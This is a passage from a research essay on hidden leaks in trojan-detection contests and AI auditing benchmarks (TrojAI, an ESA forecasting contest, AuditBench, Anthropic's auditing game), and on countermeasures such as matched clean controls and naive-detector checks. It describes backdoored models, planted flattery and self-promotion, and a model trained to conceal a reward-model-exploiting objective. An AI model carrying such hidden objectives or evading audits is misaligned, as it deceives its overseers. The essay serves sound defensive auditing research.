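The other false success came from a method that searches the changed weights for the trigger. It ranked the trigger first or second whenever the hidden behaviour didn't dominate the training data, but it ranked the trigger just as high in the control, where the trigger did nothing. The method had found a phrase that the model learned to recognise during fine-tuning. An auditor would still need to put that phrase in a prompt to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

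## Countermeasures and how to test whether they worked

Petrowitsch and colleagues exposed two false successes with only one extra fine-tuning run per backdoor. Contest organisers have mostly relied on other defences, such as changing how they make the models, how they run the test and what auditors may see. But they have seldom measured whether a change stopped the leak it was meant to stop.

### Giving clean models the same training

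The European Space Agency's 2025 contest included one matched control. The contest's models forecast spacecraft telemetry, the readings that a spacecraft sends home. According to *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026), the organisers fine-tuned one clean model 45 times. They taught 44 of the copies to react to a trigger, a short pattern in the readings, by repeating it in their forecasts. They fine-tuned the control, number 37, on clean data only. Entrants had to reconstruct every trigger, and the right answer for number 37 was all zeros.

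Of the 217 teams, 170 got a perfect score on the control. But a team that submitted zeros for every model would also have got a perfect score on it, and the runner-up entered its zeros by hand after its program failed to converge on an answer. A single control is also a weak test for false alarms, because a method that wrongly finds triggers in 20% of clean models would still pass it 80% of the time.

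The match was also imperfect because the organisers stopped fine-tuning a model once it reproduced its trigger accurately enough, and different triggers needed different amounts of training. The control had no trigger to learn, so its training may have stopped much earlier or later than the others'. Pairing each trojaned model with a clean one and stopping both after the same number of steps would give a closer match. This would roughly double the amount of fine-tuning, but would add little where organisers already train a clean model for every trojaned one.

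Setting minimum standards for the networks is a more common precaution. TrojAI's organisers wanted every network to be accurate, because one that makes consistent mistakes can look trojaned. They also wanted every network to withstand adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network that nobody has tampered with. Reese and colleagues report that false positives were still a problem throughout the programme and that teams had to build their own filters. The round 4 results suggested that adversarial training may even have caused some of the false positives.

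These standards required training many extra networks. TrojAI had 28,235 left over, more than it had released. Some were not accurate enough, and others were surplus.

Standards can also create a production clue if only one group has to meet them. Suppose an organiser trains clean and trojaned networks for a random number of epochs between 5 and 15, and a trojan reaches the required attack success rate only after 10. The released trojaned networks will have trained for 10 to 15 epochs and the clean ones for 5 to 15. A detector using only the number of epochs would have an AUC of 0.75, even though the organiser treated both groups alike until the final selection. The organiser could remove this clue by giving every trojaned network a clean partner with the same settings and discarding both if the trojaned network fails.

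### Triggers that do nothing

If only trojaned networks were trained on traffic signs with red polygons, a detector can succeed by checking which networks recognise red polygons. TrojAI's organisers often added harmless triggers to the training data. For a trojan meant to work on one class of sign, they put the same polygon on other signs and left the labels correct. Some trojans worked only if the polygon was a particular colour or in a particular place, such as the lower left of the sign.

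Training a trojaned network on harmless triggers makes the trojan more precise, but it doesn't hide that the network has learned about polygons. Hiding that requires training the clean networks on polygons too, as the organisers did in round 13. Nobody has isolated this change's effect on detection, because the organisers changed so much else in that round.

Language models posed a similar problem. In the April 2024 round, one trigger was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer". A model that had seen the phrase many times during fine-tuning would complete it as soon as it read "mercury", which Reese and colleagues say made the trojan very easy to detect. The organisers responded by changing the trojans' behaviour, so that a triggered model might answer the question correctly and then drift into an advertisement for an invented product, instead of producing a fixed text.

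The trigger was still a fixed phrase, so a model could presumably still memorise it. Detectors did far worse in the October 2024 round on instruction-following models, but the trojans weren't the only change since April. A more direct remedy would be to train the clean models on the same phrases with ordinary continuations. An auditor would then find the memorised phrases in both clean and trojaned models and have to test what they did.

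### Varying how the behaviour gets in

A third option is to leave the traces in place but plant each behaviour in several ways, so that no single trace works on every model. Sheshadri and colleagues did this in AuditBench, and also made versions of its models based on a second public model, Qwen 3 14B. This variety let them find that their best tools depended heavily on document training, which they would have missed with only one training recipe.

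Using varied training recipes requires a much larger experiment. Testing each of the 56 Llama models 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools takes 11,648 investigations. Variety also doesn't help with traces that all the recipes share. For example, all 56 models were fine-tuned to play the same fictional assistant. They also all have a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't be used to measure how often an auditor would report a planted behaviour in a model that has none.

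Organisers can also weaken a trace directly, by training from scratch where feasible or by mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* recommends mixing in as much as possible without losing the planted behaviour, though its researchers say they can't be sure that mixing leaves no other problems. They also tried suppressing chosen concepts inside the model during fine-tuning, but this did little to remove the trace.

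### Keeping the test models out of reach

TrojAI's sealed server kept people away from the test networks. Each team packed its detector into a container, a single file that holds a program and the software it needs. NIST ran each container separately in a virtual machine with no network connection. Reese and colleagues explain that the aim was an automatic detector, and that people given the test networks could have solved the problem by hand, for example by looking through a network's inputs and outputs.

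In the European contest, entrants had all 45 models on their own computers and uploaded only their answers, so the runner-up could correct the answer for model 37 by hand. The organisers limited the benefit of such corrections by scoring 15 triggers on a public leaderboard and basing the final ranking on the other 30, without telling entrants which were which. Teams could submit three times a day and had to choose two entries for the final ranking.

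Sealing a test takes a lot of engineering. Researchers often have to watch over their code as it runs, but the code submitted here had to run unattended. When a container crashed, the team had to rebuild and upload it, wait up to ten minutes for the server to detect it, and then wait again for the logs. NIST set up a separate server with a few public networks so that teams could find such faults sooner.

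The comparison of test and holdout scores in round 4 gave no sign that teams had extracted labels from the server, which is some evidence that this defence works. It doesn't address clues in the weights, because the detector has to read the weights. NIST also required official entries to be able to retrain themselves on a new set of similar networks, which could help with those clues. After a contest, organisers could retrain the winning detectors on matched controls and see how far their scores fell.

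Tool developers also need to keep the models they refine their tools on separate from the models they test them on. Sheshadri and colleagues refined their auditing tools on 12 of the AuditBench models, covering six of the 14 behaviours. The overall success rates appear to include those 12, which may slightly overstate how well the tools work.

### Fewer examples and unfamiliar test models

A detector most easily learns clues left by the way models were produced when it has a large set of labelled models. TrojAI's first round released 1,000 of them for training, and the two language-model detection rounds of 2024 released 12 and 11. Reese and colleagues say that some rounds provided only one clean and one trojaned model. The October 2024 mitigation round, in which teams had to remove trojans, released two training models.

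With so few examples, a classifier can't distinguish a real clue from a coincidence. With one model of each kind, every statistic separates them. With six of each, a statistic unrelated to the trojan still has about a 1 in 460 chance of separating them perfectly, so a search through 1,000 such statistics would find about two that do. With 60 of each, perfect separation by chance practically never happens.

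A small training set therefore makes a clue hard to discover, but it doesn't stop an auditor from using one they already suspect. An auditor who suspects that the trojaned models trained for longer can check which model in a single labelled pair has the larger norm, then apply that rule to the whole test set. Restricting the training set also hinders legitimate weight analysis. TrojAI's weight-based detectors got worse with less data, but the models were growing at the same time, so the effect of the smaller training sets is hard to judge.

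If organisers make the test models by a different process, a detection rule based on their original training script should fail. The organisers of the 2022 NeurIPS challenge did this in its final round. A good score on such models is evidence that a method doesn't rely on the script, but a bad score can have several causes, as it did in round 13.

### Trojans that nobody announces

Researchers who know the answer can adjust a method until its output looks right. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, that tested for this by keeping some trojans secret. The contest used one image classifier with 16 trojans. The organisers disclosed 12 of the triggers, and entrants produced pictures or captions to help other people recognise them. For the other four, entrants knew only that the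 trigger was some natural object in the photograph, and they could use any method to identify it.

The four triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Five entries made 20 guesses in total and got 15 right. Two entries, including the one that *TextCAVs* (2024) describes, found all four triggers. The trojans were weak and worked on only 18–40% of the images containing the trigger, so a contest with TrojAI's usual threshold would have rejected them.

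The potted plant caused the network to classify images as a punching bag, but one entry's answer was boxing gloves. An ordinary network might also associate gloves with a punching bag, so the method had probably found a normal association instead of the planted one. *TextCAVs* avoids this by measuring how strongly each of many concepts pushes the trojaned network and a clean one towards a class, then looking for the largest differences. The other fully successful entry also compared the trojaned network with a clean one.

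Keeping triggers secret takes little extra work, but it works only once, and the competition's report names all four. The disclosed trojans can also show entrants what to expect. In the European contest, the winner assumed that people had designed the triggers and chosen simple, conspicuous shapes. His program started with 35 candidates, such as steps and square waves, at about the strength of an example in the contest's documentation. That example was a sine wave, and Kotowski and colleagues suggest it may have helped the third-placed team reconstruct an upside-down sine wave better than anyone else.

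To guard against guesswork, the organisers included a randomly generated trigger. Only a few of the top teams, including the winner, reconstructed it accurately. His method could therefore recover a pattern from the model itself, however much his guesses helped with other triggers.

### Deciding what auditors may see

Whether a clue is fair can depend on the auditor, so an organiser can set several levels of access and report the results for each. Anthropic did this in its auditing game. The table shows how many hours passed before a team discovered that the model knew about the invented reward-model errors.

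| Team | Training data | Access to the model | Sparse autoencoders | Researcher-hours | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | weights | yes | 1.5 | yes |
| 2 | yes | weights | yes | 31 | yes |
| 3 | yes | weights, but only queried it | no | 10 | yes |
| 4 | no | queries only | no | over 70 | no |

Team 3 won without using its weights, so team 4 probably failed because it lacked the training data rather than the weights. The comparison is imperfect because team 4 came from outside Anthropic and the teams differed in size and background. Anthropic had also planned only one team with sparse autoencoders, but split it in two during the game after one member found the documents before most of the others were awake.

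Anthropic also prohibited some comparisons, such as checking the supplied data against the company's real training data, which would have exposed the additions at once. Taylor and colleagues' ban on identifying the original models served the same purpose. Such rules are easy to impose but depend on the auditors' cooperation.

Even so, several accidental clues remained. The language model that wrote the synthetic documents kept reusing the same invented names, and team 3 found its first document by searching for "Carlos Mendoza". The documents were also next to each other in the data, so finding one meant finding several. The organisers failed to remove tags marking a hidden scratchpad from 44 of about 70,000 training conversations, and team 2 used the tags in its investigation. Anthropic believes none of these slips decided the outcome.

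Varying the names, scattering the documents and filtering out stray tags would have taken little effort. The descriptions of the errors are harder to deal with. Paraphrasing them defeats a keyword search, but a semantic search would probably still find them. An organiser can't leave the documents out of training either, because models that Anthropic trained without them showed much less of the planted behaviour. An organiser could hide the documents from the auditors, but the model would still have been trained on them and might reproduce their contents.

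File details are easier to clean up. One script can load every model, reset its counters, save it in the same format and give it a random name and a common date. TrojAI's February 2024 round used networks that detect the traffic of hijacked computers. In March the organisers repeated the round with randomised device addresses in the training data, so that the networks couldn't rely on them. Both rounds used the same architectures, dataset and poisoning method, but the number of training networks rose from 48 to 384, so comparing the rounds doesn't isolate the effect of randomising the addresses.

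### Testing for leaks with naive detectors

Anthropic's researchers tried semantic search only after their auditing game had ended. About one text in 10,000 was a synthetic document, so someone reading texts at random would need to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one. The search ranked a synthetic document 20th. If the researchers had run the search beforehand, they would have known not to read too much into team 1's success.

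Any organiser can run this kind of check before releasing the models. The idea is to build detectors that are deliberately too crude to find a planted behaviour, and see whether they succeed anyway:

1. Train one classifier on file details alone, such as size, date, name and saved settings.
2. Train another on the norm of each layer's weights.
3. If auditors will see training data, search it for a few obvious phrases and count how many texts a person would have to read.
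4. Score the classifiers on the test models, repair any leak, and publish the final scores beside those of the real entries.

The scores need a yardstick, because a useless detector will rarely get an AUC of exactly 0.5. With *m* clean and *n* trojaned test models and no tied scores, its standard error is

√((*m* + *n* + 1) / (12*mn*))

For 60 of each, the standard error is √(121/43,200), or about 0.053. A detector that guesses at random has an AUC within two standard errors of 0.5 about 95% of the time, so an AUC above roughly 0.60 from a naive detector is a warning of leakage. The table applies the same rule to the sizes of several TrojAI test sets, assuming that half the models in each were trojaned.

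| Test models | TrojAI round of that size | Standard error | Warning level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | language models, April 2024 | 0.173 | 0.84 |
| 60 | malware detection, December 2024 | 0.075 | 0.65 |
| 120 | Android malware, November 2023 | 0.053 | 0.60 |
| 504 | sentiment of reviews, March 2021 | 0.026 | 0.55 |

An organiser who tries many naive detectors needs a higher threshold. With 120 models, a useless detector has about a 3% chance of scoring above 0.60, but if the organiser tries ten independent ones, the chance that at least one does so is about 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.64 reduces that chance to about 5%.

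A high score from a detector that uses file dates almost certainly indicates a leak, since a trojan has no effect on the date. A high score from a detector that uses weight norms is ambiguous because a trojan may also affect the norms, so the organiser should rerun that detector with matched controls.

When auditors answer in words, the equivalent of a naive detector is a guesser that never sees the model. In AuditBench, its ten guesses would probably include flattery and self-promotion, both of which are planted behaviours. If the guesses covered three of the 14 planted behaviours, the guesser would succeed 21% of the time, which would make the agent's 35.5% from ordinary conversation look much less impressive.

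Kotowski and colleagues published a naive score. Entries were ranked by their average error as a fraction of each trigger's range, and an entry of all zeros had an error of 0.173. The organisers' own trigger-inversion method had an error of 0.150, only 13% lower. The winner's error was 0.044, 74% lower than the all-zeros entry's. Only half the teams did better than all zeros.

Passing the check doesn't prove there is no leak. With 120 test models, a real clue with an AUC of 0.55 would exceed the warning level only about one time in six. The check also covers only the clues someone thought to try. An organiser who had tried only the average weight norm in round 11 of TrojAI would have missed what Huster and colleagues found in the separate norms. A naive detector that tests clues one by one will also miss a strong clue made up of many faint ones.

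### Whether cleaned-up models are still realistic

Removing traces can make a planted behaviour less like a real one. An actual attacker may well fine-tune carelessly, leave revealing dates on the files and train for too long. If organisers erase all these traces, they may reject a detector that would have caught the attacker. Some methods of hiding traces also change the behaviour, as when mixing weakened the planted beliefs in Llama. Others leave new traces that no ordinary attacker would produce, as the evasive trojans did.

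The objection is a good argument against scrubbing the trojaned models, but a much weaker one against matched controls, which leave the trojaned models alone and give the clean ones a similar history. This is usually more realistic, because public repositories contain many models that people have fine-tuned for harmless reasons. According to Kotowski and colleagues, spacecraft operators have to retrain their forecasting models regularly as conditions change, and an innocent change in the data can look like poisoning. An auditor there would usually compare a poisoned model with an honest update, such as number 37, rather than with a model nobody had touched since its original training.

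It is harder to make a planted objective resemble one that arose naturally. Anthropic acknowledges that its model may have been unrealistically secretive, because the researchers trained it to hide its objective. Cleaning up the documents would not correct that. Organisers have no production record of a naturally misaligned model to copy, so they have to guess which traces it would have.

Challenge organisers can at least avoid relying on a single guess about which comparison matters by scoring each detector against both ordinary clean models and matched controls. A company screening downloads for careless attackers might reasonably care about the first score, if the clean models it receives really are unmodified. For a developer auditing its own models, all of which have been through long and varied training, the score against matched controls is more relevant.
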